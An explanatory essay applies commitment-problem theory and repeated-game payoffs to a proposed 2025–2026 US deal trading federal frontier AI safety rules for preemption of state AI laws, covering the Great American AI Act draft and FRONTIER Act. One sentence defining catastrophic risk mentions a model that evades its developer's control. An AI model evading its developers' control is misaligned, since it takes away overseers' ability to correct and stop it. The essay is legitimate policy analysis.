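# How Rival Political Factions Can Make a Policy Bargain Credible, and What That Means for Trading AI Safety Rules for Preemption of State Laws

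## Why a trade that benefits both sides can still fail

In a policy bargain, two political factions each accept a policy they dislike to get one they want. Legislatures depend on such bargains because few interests have a majority alone. Members from farm districts vote for food stamps, members from cities vote for farm subsidies, and both benefit. Yet factions also reject bargains that would leave both better off, sometimes knowing exactly what they are giving up. Each fears that the other will take its half of the trade and then withhold, underfund or repeal the rest.

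One such bargain, under discussion in the United States in 2025 and 2026, concerns artificial intelligence. The safety side wants binding federal rules on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), and the preemption side wants Congress to override state AI laws. Each could give the other what it wants. The division does not follow party lines exactly. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a House proposal with sponsors from both parties.

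### Preemption, floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It is based on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal statutes "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to apply them. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, divides preemption into express and implied.

Preemption is express when a federal statute specifies which state laws it overrides. For instance, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 stopped states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services". Bullock (2025) points out in *AI Federalism* that the Act left in place state laws on airlines' liability for damaged luggage, airport zoning and the licensing of pilots.

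Preemption is implied when a court infers from a statute's structure and purpose that Congress meant to displace state law. A court may find that federal regulation is so pervasive that it leaves the states no room in that field, in which case even state laws that agree with the federal ones are preempted. It may also find that a state law conflicts with a federal one, either because no one could obey both or because the state law gets in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve. The Supreme Court illustrated the first kind of conflict with a federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil and a state ban on avocados with less than 8%.

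A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states be stricter, which a federal ceiling does not allow. It can be hard to tell from a statute which of the two it creates. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver's lawyers argued under state law that a car without a driver's side airbag was negligently designed. Federal safety rules had deliberately given carmakers a choice of restraints. The Supreme Court held that the state claim would defeat the purpose of offering that choice, so what looked like a minimum standard was also a ceiling.

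Even when a statute has an express preemption clause, a court can find implied preemption beyond it, so the safety side could concede more than the text appears to give. Drafters guard against this with savings clauses, which shield named categories of state law. The preemption side may get less preemption than it bargained for, since the Supreme Court has at times presumed that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers. Adkins and colleagues describe the Court's use of that presumption as inconsistent.

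### One Congress cannot bind the next

Two factions in Congress cannot rely on a court to enforce their bargain, as a buyer and a seller with the same worry could by signing a contract. Courts will enforce a statute while it stands, but no court will order Congress to pass a promised bill or to keep an old one. Under American constitutional law, "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors", and when two statutes contradict each other, the later one prevails. Ohio once "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat, but the Supreme Court held that this wording did not bind later legislatures.

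In *Legislative Entrenchment*, Posner and Vermeule (2002) discuss the Canfield case and argue against keeping the rule that one legislature cannot bind the next. They write that a power to bind successors would let political actors make commitments to one another, and they see it as no more objectionable than the many other ways a legislature shapes the next one's choices. They describe the rule's drawback fairly, but the Supreme Court has kept the rule and restated it in 2012, so a bargain over AI has to work without a power to bind successors.

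Politicians have indirect ways to make a policy last. Levinson and Sachs point out in the *Yale Law Journal* that a party can entrench its policies without changing the formal rules. They give changes to public-sector labor law as an example. Unions generally support Democratic candidates, so a law that strengthens or weakens unions also affects later elections. Such methods make a reversal harder, but they cannot make it unlawful.

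### The trade in numbers

Suppose each side gains 10 a year from the concession it receives and loses 4 a year from the concession it makes, in arbitrary units. Zero represents the reversion point, the policy that applies if the two sides reach no new agreement. Here, that means state AI laws stay in force and there are no binding federal rules on frontier AI. If both sides deliver, each gains 10 − 4 = 6 a year. If only one delivers, it loses 4 a year and the other gains 10.

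| | Preemption side delivers | Preemption side withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety side delivers** | 6 for each | Safety side −4, preemption side 10 |
| **Safety side withholds** | Safety side 10, preemption side −4 | 0 for each |

Suppose the two sides choose once, at the same time, and nobody can enforce a promise. If the preemption side delivers, the safety side gets 10 by withholding and 6 by delivering. If the preemption side withholds, the safety side gets 0 by withholding and −4 by delivering. Withholding is better by 4 in both cases. The preemption side faces the same payoffs, so both sides withhold and get 0. Together they forgo 12 a year by not both delivering.

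Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Talking beforehand does not help, because a promise to deliver does not change any of the four payoffs. Repeating the game can change the outcome under conditions described in the theory of repeated games.

### Why the AI trade is lopsided

Congress can get around the single-round problem by putting both halves of the trade into one bill, so that neither can pass without the other. Legislators routinely do this with public works, combining everyone's projects in an omnibus bill. It works well there because the projects are similar and their funding starts at about the same time.

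In the AI trade, preemption needs little beyond enactment, while safety rules depend on later work by Congress and an agency. From the day the preemption clause takes effect, a company that faces a state AI law can ask a court to hold it unenforceable, without any agency having to hire staff first. For the safety rules to work, Congress has to fund them, usually every year. An agency has to recruit staff who understand frontier models, turn the statute's general commands into specific requirements, and enforce those requirements against companies that may fight them in court.

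So when the bill passes, the safety side loses 4 a year for certain and gains 10 only if the promised safety rules are written, funded and enforced. If p is the probability that this happens (the delivery probability), the safety side's expected gain is 10p − 4 a year. The preemption side gains 10 for certain and loses 4 only if the rules materialize, so its expected gain is 10 − 4p a year.

| Delivery probability p | Safety side, 10p − 4 | Preemption side, 10 − 4p |
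|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 7.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 8.4 |
| 0.2 | −2 | 9.2 |
| 0 | −4 | 10 |

The safety side should refuse the trade if p is below 0.4. The preemption side gains at every value of p, and gains most when delivery fails completely.

One side can be right to refuse a bargain even when the two sides together would gain from it. At p = 0.3 the combined gain would be 7.8 a year, but the preemption side would gain 8.8 while the safety side lost 1. The safety side therefore refuses, and the preemption side gets 0. If something raised p to 0.5, the safety side would gain 1 and the preemption side would get 8 instead of 0. The preemption side therefore has a selfish reason to bind itself to the deal, as long as it cannot get preemption some other way.

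The 0.4 threshold is the safety side's loss from the concession divided by the value it places on federal rules (4/10), so it changes with either number. A safety side that valued federal rules at 20 would accept any p above 0.2, while one that valued them at 5 would need p above 0.8. Bullock argues that the scope of preemption should match the scope of the federal policy that comes with it. If a narrower clause cut the safety side's loss from 4 to 2, the threshold would fall to 0.2, though the clause would presumably be worth less to the preemption side too. The calculation also treats preemption as certain, which is a slight overstatement given how courts can read such clauses.

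### Where the idea comes from

Political scientists knew about this problem long before anyone proposed to trade AI rules. Earlier theories of Congress described a market in votes, in which a member gives up a vote on an issue that matters little at home in exchange for a vote on one that matters a lot. In *The Industrial Organization of Congress*, Weingast and Marshall (1988) objected that these theories left out what could happen in later sessions, when members may "amend, abolish, or simply ignore previous agreements".

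Their main example has almost the same structure as the AI trade. One group of legislators wants dams and bridges. Another wants a regulatory agency that will serve its constituents year after year. They exchange votes, and the dams get built. Nothing in the exchange then stops the first group from joining a new majority to revoke the agency's benefits. The second group therefore discounts what it hopes to gain by the chance of reneging, and may turn the deal down. The expression 10p − 4 shows this calculation.

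A bargain is also harder to enforce when its votes fall at different times. A member who promises to support a later bill may afterwards say that opinion at home has shifted, which only that member is in a position to judge. If the bill has changed in the meantime, the member can also say, perhaps truthfully, that the promise covered the old version.

Weingast and Marshall thought that Congress's committees solved this problem. In their model, only the committee with jurisdiction over a subject can bring a bill on that subject to the floor, and its members keep their committee seats for as long as they want them and win reelection. If the agency's supporters control the committee that oversees it, the dam builders can assemble a majority for repeal and still never get a vote, because the committee can refuse to release the bill.

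A committee's veto has gaps as protection for AI safety rules. It blocks new legislation, but an agency that depends on annual funding needs new legislation to keep operating, and a different committee usually writes the spending bill. The veto also protects a faction only while that faction controls the committee. Finally, the model assumes that parties place no constraints on individual members, a simplification that was defensible in 1988 but is much less so now.

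The general argument comes from the study of war. Because fighting is costly and risky, under very broad conditions there is some settlement that both states would prefer. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders fail to reach it, and found essentially two explanations. States may have private information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may see the settlement but be unable to trust each other to keep it.

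His example of the second case is two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but each prefers that both live in peace to a gunfight. A deal to leave each other alone would benefit both, but without a sheriff neither can credibly promise to keep it. A long future doesn't help them, because a dead man cannot retaliate. (The safety side's position is less final, since a later Congress could give the states their powers back.) Factions in Congress do live under a government that enforces the law, but it enforces whatever the current law is, and that law is what the factions are bargaining over.

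Daron Acemoglu generalized this last point in "Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?" (2003). He argues that because the state enforces contracts, nobody can enforce one against the people who control the state. Those people can go back on a promise, and others plan accordingly. The Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, holds that private parties will bargain their way to an efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights at the start, if bargaining is costless and contracts are enforceable. A political version would predict that factions always find the policies that produce the most and then compensate the losers, but it would require contracts that bind whoever holds power.

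Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas tested this idea in a laboratory experiment in *The Political Coase Theorem*. Players reached better outcomes for the group when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when only some of them had the extra means of commitment. Senators may behave differently from laboratory subjects, but the result suggests that the ability to commit has an effect of its own.

### Sincere partners who cannot deliver

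Fearon rules out bad faith as the explanation. In his commitment problems, the parties understand each other's motives perfectly, and those motives never change. The bargain still fails because of what each side will later have the power and the incentive to do.

Good faith is also not enough in Congress because the person who makes a promise is often not the person who has to keep it. Weingast and Marshall put average net turnover at 10 percent per term, and noted that newcomers tend to want different things from the members they beat. Majorities change as well. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats are set to hold both chambers from January 2027. A Republican committee chair who sincerely promised in the autumn of 2026 to move a safety bill the following spring would no longer be chair when the time came. Even a leader who stays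 in office cannot bind the colleagues who write spending bills, the president, or the head of an agency.

In the running example, suppose the safety side is certain that its partner is sincere, but puts the chance that the partner's allies will fund and enforce the rules at 0.35. Then p is 0.35, and the safety side should refuse the deal even though it trusts its partner completely. More evidence of good intentions would not raise p. It would rise only if delivery depended less on the partner's future power, or if whoever holds power by then would lose a lot by failing to deliver.

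### Four routes of breach

Breach here means any failure to deliver one's half of a bargain, whatever the motive. The safety half can fail in four ways.

1. Congress never passes the rules. The safety side votes for preemption now in return for a bill later, and the later bill dies. Most supporters of the 2025 proposal for a moratorium, a ban on state AI laws for a set time with little or no federal rule in their place, presented it as a first step of this kind, with a federal framework to follow. Bullock objects that preempting first lowers Congress's incentive to write the framework at all, since one side already has what it wanted from the trade.

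2. Congress passes the rules and never funds them. The statute stands, and the agency that should carry it out lacks the staff to do so.

3. The agency has the money and never enforces the rules. Posner and Vermeule imagine a law against bicycles in a park which a later legislature cannot repeal. It can still tell the park police to concentrate on litter and ignore the cyclists, and every word of the bicycle law remains in place.

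4. A later Congress repeals or amends the rules. An amendment can do most of the work of a repeal, for example by redefining which models the rules cover.

Once enacted, preemption faces mainly the last of these risks, so the preemption side also has reason to fear a change of majority. The safety rules face all four. Suppose each step has an 80 percent chance of going well, given that the earlier ones did. The probability p that the rules are in force in any given year is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41, barely above the safety side's threshold. Combining both halves in one bill removes the first risk and raises p to 0.51. If each step has only a 70 percent chance, a single bill gives 0.34, and the safety side should still turn it down.

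## The AI trade: federal safety rules for an end to state laws

### From a moratorium to a trade

Supporters of preemption first tried to win it without giving much in return. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, agreed on a five-year version. Blackburn soon backed out, saying that Congress should pass federal protections before it blocked state laws. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium from the bill.

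That autumn Dean Ball, who had recently worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, proposed a trade instead. Congress would preempt state AI laws and put the main requirements of SB 53 into federal law. SB 53 is a California statute that makes frontier developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Anton Leicht liked the idea but thought it offered safety groups too little. They already had SB 53 and saw little danger of losing it, so they would not break with their allies to get the same rules in federal law. He thought they would need at least light testing of models before release, or some regulation of the companies themselves.

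In November a draft executive order against state AI laws leaked, while Republicans were trying to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. Leicht, in *The Night Before Preemption*, read the draft as a "forcing function". Opponents of preemption were content to wait, because state laws stayed in force as long as Congress did nothing, and the order threatened to make waiting less comfortable. The defense bill passed without preemption, and President Trump signed an order on December 11. An executive order cannot displace state law by itself, but this one directed federal agencies to pressure the states, partly through a Justice Department task force that would sue them.

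In the running example, the order was an attempt to lower the safety side's reversion point, which is what it gets without a deal. Suppose the safety side expected to lose a quarter of the value of state laws even if it refused. Refusing would then be worth −1 a year instead of 0, and the safety side should accept a deal with any delivery probability above 0.3, down from 0.4. This only follows if the threat works, and six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

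On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework and, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*, asked Congress to turn it into law by the end of the year. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) describes the framework as comparatively light-touch and lists child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, free speech and education among its subjects. Binding rules on frontier models are not on that list. In June the White House offered to pair preemption with bills on children's online safety and deepfakes. That offer might give a parents' group what it most wants, but someone worried about catastrophic risk would still lose state laws and gain no federal rules on frontier models.

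By then the politics had changed for another reason. In April the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defense. *Congress Should Do Something* (Charlie Bullock, 2026) describes how officials who had dismissed such risks began to discuss them, and the White House ordered a voluntary program to test frontier models' offensive cyber capabilities before release. On June 12 the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from a related model, Fable 5, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw it from the public. AI companies now faced federal control even without a federal statute.

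### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had supported the moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan had favored more oversight of AI and wrote that Mythos persuaded her to join. In an op-ed quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the two argued that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

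The safety half applied to large frontier developers, with a revenue threshold of $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. These developers would have to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks and follow them, report safety incidents to federal and state regulators, submit to audits by licensed private organizations, and not retaliate against whistleblowers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Violations could bring civil penalties and court injunctions, and state attorneys general would share the power to enforce the rules.

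California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) had already passed laws much like this. Bullock argues that the safety side still stood to gain from the draft. He gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with the California law by publishing a cursory framework in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more, whereas the draft would have let the Commerce Department set a "minimum quality" for such documents and update the rules as the technology changed. He also argues that the federal government needs practice, because no agency can build the necessary expertise in a few months if AI becomes a serious national security problem within a few years.

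The agency in charge would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for AI testing and standards. The draft moved it out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, established it in statute and made it responsible for licensing and overseeing auditors. It also let CAISI pay technical experts more than the usual federal scale. The draft authorized a budget of $100 million a year, compared with a current appropriation of $15 million. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, so the safety side could vote for the draft and not get the full amount. CAISI would also answer to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who according to Bullock has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety.

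In return, the draft would have preempted, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defined development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including setting training objectives, training and fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. States could still regulate what happens at or after deployment. The draft also preserved common-law claims, such as product liability, and laws that apply to everyone, such as civil rights and consumer privacy laws.

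### What "specifically regulating" covers

Even people who had studied the draft disagreed about which laws it would override. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier safety laws and preempt two other California laws, one of them only in part. The first requires developers to post summaries of their training data, and the second requires large AI services to watermark generated images, audio and video. The Washington Examiner reported that the draft would not override the Illinois law.

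Bullock's list is much longer. He thinks the draft would almost certainly have preempted a Texas law against developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, Colorado's replacement for its law on algorithmic bias, and some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions. He is less sure about the many state laws on chatbots and children.

No existing preemption statute uses the words "specifically regulating", so a court would have to compare them with similar phrases. Some statutes preempt state laws "relating to" a subject, which covers almost any law that mentions the subject. The federal law on spam email preempts state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, so a court only has to look at the state law's text. Bullock expects courts to place "specifically regulating" between the two and to ask what a state law does in practice.

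Suppose a state forbids companies to operate chatbots that engage in sexual role play with children. On its face, the law regulates operation, which the draft left to the states. But if a company can comply only by training the model differently, it could argue that the law really regulates development. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). California had banned the sale of meat from pigs handled in ways it disapproved of, and federal law barred states from adding to the rules for slaughterhouses. The Court held that federal law preempted the sales ban because it functioned as a command to slaughterhouses.

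This uncertainty increases what the safety side expects to give up in the trade. Suppose it thinks a court is equally likely to read the clause narrowly, in which case it loses 2 a year, or broadly, in which case it loses 6. Its expected loss is then 4 a year, as in the running example. Writing the narrow reading into the bill would halve that loss, and Bullock suggested an amendment that would do this. The amendment would also have helped show what the sponsor believed, since a sponsor who thought the clause was already narrow would lose nothing by saying so in the bill.

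He thought the June draft contained the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but that Congress should not pass it as written. He cared less about the existing state laws than about the ones states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when models will be more capable and the risks harder to deny.

### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors narrowed the clause. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which reworked part of the June draft after seven weeks of comments.

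| | June discussion draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Large frontier developers, with a $500 million revenue threshold | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for two tiers of larger developers |
| **Who administers it** | CAISI, with $100 million a year authorized | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| **Penalties** | Civil penalties and injunctions | Up to $1 million per violation per day, and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order |
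| **State laws overridden** | Those "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model, for three years | State requirements on frontier developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting |
| **Whistleblowers** | Protection from retaliation | No provision |

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the three tiers. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model and must report critical safety incidents. A developer with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it and have its compliance audited annually. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also retain an outside organization to judge continuously whether its safeguards are adequate. A catastrophic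 risk is one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Such an incident could involve, for example, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control.

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. This would give the safety side a way to stop a dangerous model in an emergency. It would also protect companies, because no federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds through any other procedure, and a company could challenge an order in court. Companies may value that limit highly after what happened to Fable 5.

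The summary names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets of preemption. The bill would preserve state laws protecting minors, rules on how people deploy and use AI, and states' rules for their own purchases. The summary gives no end date for the preemption. This is close to the matching scope that Bullock had argued for, which he calls one-to-one preemption. He endorsed the bill as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill. These reversals suggest that the breadth of preemption was an obstacle for some critics in June, and that they did not oppose every trade.

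*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill never mentions CAISI and that the Commerce Secretary would appoint the new Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. Another LessWrong essay, *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, raises the possibility that a court might strike down the federal rules after the state laws had already been preempted. The federal requirements would also take time to apply. Under the bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the largest developers would not have to retain an outside assessor until a year after the first one with capacity gets a license.

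### The midterms and Trahan's revisions

LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In the Senate, talks between Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, stalled in September. In November the Democrats won both chambers, and on November 19 Trahan published revisions that would keep stronger state laws in force, making the federal rules a minimum rather than the maximum Obernolte had bargained for.

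This would be hard to call a breach, because Congress had enacted nothing and neither side had delivered its half of the bargain. The sponsors had written in a June op-ed, quoted in Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), that their draft "isn't a final product". Within a week of the release, Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026) reported that Trahan was open to changes. The case for breach is somewhat stronger for the July bill, because both had put their names to a specific text. Still, members often revise their own bills, and cosponsoring a bill is not a promise to oppose every later version.

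The timing suggests a change in bargaining power. Suppose a deal with a delivery probability of 0.7 is worth 3 a year to the safety side. Before the election, the safety side's alternative to the deal was worth close to 0. With Democrats in control of both chambers, there is some chance, q, of getting federal rules without conceding preemption. If those rules were as likely to be delivered as the ones in the deal, that chance would be worth 7q a year. The safety side should hold out if q is above about 0.43, because 7q is then more than 3.

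The true q is probably lower. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Leicht warned safety advocates in 2025 that a partisan bill was unlikely to become law. At q = 0.2, the safety side would expect 1.4 a year from holding out. That is less than the deal offers but a much better fallback than nothing, so the safety side could ask for better terms even if it still wanted a deal.

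But the preemption side probably can't accept a floor. It would lose 2.8 a year from the federal rules, at the same delivery probability, and get little in exchange. Some states might stop legislating once they thought the federal rules adequate, but they wouldn't have to. The revisions therefore make more sense as an opening position for the next Congress than as terms both sides could accept.

They may also hurt the safety side. A Republican who watches a Democratic partner reopen the ceiling two weeks after winning an election can reasonably expect Democrats to reopen an enacted ceiling too. Enactment would have made that harder, because if Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act in the summer, Trahan would have needed both chambers and the president's signature to change it. Delay has considerably weakened the preemption side's bargaining position, as Leicht predicted.

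### Should the two sides deal at all?

Leicht argues for a deal on the grounds that both factions are losing influence. As more people encounter AI, voters worry about jobs and children, and politicians respond. Unions and child safety groups will help safety advocates defeat a moratorium, because it threatens their laws too, but they have no particular reason to help pass rules about catastrophic risk. If safety advocates get a clause into another group's bill, it will be among the first things cut when the bill runs into trouble. So safety advocates could keep blocking preemption and still never get the rules they want. Leicht thinks they should trade now, while the people they would be negotiating with at least understand the technology.

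Events have partly matched Leicht's expectations. The White House's June offer of child safety and deepfake bills fits the politics he described. But he doubted that warning shots would help the safety side much, and Mythos seems to have helped it a great deal. In autumn 2025, Ball offered little more than SB 53. By July 2026, Obernolte was sponsoring mandatory audits and emergency orders, so the safety groups that waited saw a better offer, though not a law. Leicht also feared that the midterms would make AI politics uglier, but Klaassen, Klonick and Smith report that AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign.

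Industry's case for preemption is strongest where a law affects how companies build models. A developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so the strictest state can in effect set the rule for the whole country, though people in the other 49 states never voted for its legislators. Complying with fifty sets of rules is also hardest for small companies. Trahan's office notes that California's training-data law has no size threshold, so a startup has to comply as a frontier lab does. A single standard would give developers what Obernolte calls "clear rules of the road" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

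State laws on frontier safety still differ fairly little. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the three state laws as substantially identical. The differences are in laws on other subjects, such as chatbots, training data and discrimination. This helps explain why the scope of preemption is so hard to settle. A clause limited to frontier safety would remove few conflicting rules, but one broad enough to remove the rest would take laws away from people who gain nothing from the federal bill.

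Some of those people think the states should keep regulating AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, told the Washington Examiner that "the states should continue to lead on AI protections". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warned of a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

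Their best argument is that three large states have passed frontier safety laws and Congress has passed none, so a federal ceiling would move future decisions from legislatures that act to one that mostly doesn't. A ceiling written in 2026 could also stay in force after the understanding of AI behind it is out of date. But states lack the expertise and legal powers to do what a federal agency could, and this weakness in the position matters more as the models improve. Carson's group seems open to some federal bill. ARI said the FRONTIER Act improved on the draft but needed critical changes, and complained that it gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

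The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has described the preemption side's offer to people worried about frontier AI as "nothing", which in the numerical example is a trade with p = 0. That description fits the moratorium well and, on catastrophic risk, it also fits the White House's June offer. It does not fit the FRONTIER Act, whose text offers more than any state has enacted, though it might not be enforced.

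### What each side fears, and who can bind whom

The safety side fears above all that it will lose the state laws and get federal rules that nobody enforces. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors tried to address this by letting state attorneys general sue, so that, as Trahan's office put it, "the federal government isn't a single point of failure". But if the federal attorney general sues a developer over the same transparency or reporting violations, the state's case has to stop while the federal one is pending. An administration that wanted to protect a company could stall the state's case by filing its own suit and pursuing it slowly.

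The preemption side fears that the safety side will get the federal rules and then push for more. Advocates could return to state legislatures and propose laws that regulate deployment but force changes in training. They could also ask the next Congress for stricter rules, with a federal agency already in place to carry them out. Leicht advised the safety side to keep its requests narrow, because every unrelated demand added to the bill makes the deal less attractive to the side that has to concede it.

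No negotiator can rule out these outcomes alone. A safety group can promise to support a bill, or at least to stay quiet about it, but it cannot stop a parents' group from lobbying in Sacramento or a state legislator from writing another bill. Negotiating also puts the group's alliances at risk, because if the talks fail, its partners will remember that it was willing to trade away their laws. Leicht therefore recommended keeping early talks private. That protects the negotiators, but it also means few people will know if someone goes back on what they said.

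Companies are divided too. In late 2025 Leicht noted that the big developers had said very little in public about preemption, while the super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) were preparing to fight over it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backs a super PAC on the preemption side, and Anthropic has ties to one on the safety side. Each super PAC could promise not to target supporters of a deal, but neither could make that promise for the other or for a new group with new donors.

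The two sponsors have limited power as well. IAPP's *A View from DC* notes that neither had a leadership role on the committee that would handle the bill, and Bullock saw no sign that either party's leaders were behind the draft. Party leaders can decide whether a bill gets a vote, so their promises count for more than a sponsor's. From January the Democrats will make that decision in both chambers, so Republicans who want preemption will need a promise from Democratic leaders, who did not negotiate the July text.

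Trump is in an unusual position because he could affect both halves of the trade. His signature would turn preemption into law, and his appointees would decide how seriously to enforce the safety rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, his Commerce Secretary would choose the official responsible for the safety half. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Trump could raise the delivery probability more than anyone else by committing his administration to the rules, but if he did so by executive order, he could easily reverse it.

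## How enacted bargains are undone

Even if Congress passed both halves of the AI trade in one bill, a later Congress could repeal the safety rules or refuse to fund them, and an administration could decline to enforce them. Political scientists have studied how often this happens to federal laws, and their work suggests that the safety side should worry less about repeal than about lost funding or enforcement.

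### How often Congress changes its own laws

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied all 2,059 federal programs established between 1971 and 2003. They found high rates of cuts, alterations and terminations, and higher rates when control of Congress had changed parties, according to the University of Chicago's *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, summarized their figures in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank. In each of its first ten years, a program has a 4 to 5 percent chance of changing substantially or ending, and about a 1 percent chance of ending outright. These risks are much lower for programs that survive their first decade or so.

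The earlier calculation of p used a guess of 80 percent for the chance that no later Congress repeals or guts the safety rules, and these rates help check it. If the rules faced a 1 percent risk each year, the chance that they were still intact would average about 95 percent over ten years. At 4.5 percent a year, it would average about 78 percent. The 95 percent figure is too optimistic because it leaves out damaging amendments, and the 78 percent figure is too pessimistic because it counts some changes that improve a program. But many federal programs pay people who will defend them, and AI safety rules would not, so 80 percent still looks reasonable.

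Repeals are rare partly because they are hard to pass. Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead classified every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years. In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa reports that repeals were less likely to pass either chamber than new laws, amendments, reauthorizations or spending bills. A repeal offers only a return to the old policy, so its sponsor can't add something for each hesitant colleague, as the sponsor of a new law can. Groups that benefit from the law will also fight for it, and the party that passed it will defend its own record. The risk of repeal rises for about ten years after enactment and then falls. After 40 years it is 4 percent, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Handicapping GOP prospects of repealing Obamacare in the 114th Congress*.

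A majority is most likely to repeal laws when it is united and has just returned from a long time out of power. When Republicans took both chambers in 1995, a standard-deviation increase in their ideological cohesion raised the estimated probability of repeal by 208 percent, according to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015). For a majority that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater cohesion made no difference. The Democrats who take over in January 2027 last held both chambers four years earlier, so laws they want to undo have had little time to accumulate. Trump can also veto any repeal they pass until January 2029.

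Amendments follow a different pattern. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) studied which significant laws Congress later amended. They looked at whether different parties controlled Congress and the presidency at enactment, and at how far apart the House and Senate were ideologically. They found that laws made by diverse coalitions were less durable than those made by strong, unified ones. That finding is discouraging for a bargain between rival factions, but Ragusa and Birkhead found that a bill backed by the whole majority party is more likely to be repealed than one backed by half of each party, as Patashnik noted in the same interview.

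The two findings are compatible. A compromise gives each party some provisions it wants to keep and others it would like to reopen, so both would rather amend the law than repeal it. If the AI trade followed this pattern, the safety side would face little risk of repeal but a much greater risk of an amendment that raised the threshold for who must comply. Amendments can also strengthen a law, and Maltzman and Shipan counted laws that Congress strengthened as well as those it weakened.

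### Why some laws last

Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* examines reforms meant to benefit the general public, often against the wishes of powerful groups. Its cases include taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation, emissions trading, welfare and government procurement, according to Brown University. Kelman (2008), who helped lead the procurement reforms, reviewed the book in *How to sustain reforms*. Most of the reforms eroded, though not necessarily through repeal. Congress sometimes left a reform in law but passed new policies that defeated its purpose, which Patashnik calls smothering.

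The 1986 tax reform was a bargain in which Congress closed many tax breaks and used the revenue to lower rates. Mehrotra and Bayer describe its partial unraveling. Congress added new breaks over the following years, and the top rate, which the reform had cut to 28 percent, had risen to 39.6 percent by 1993. Congress thus weakened both parts of the bargain without repealing the Act.

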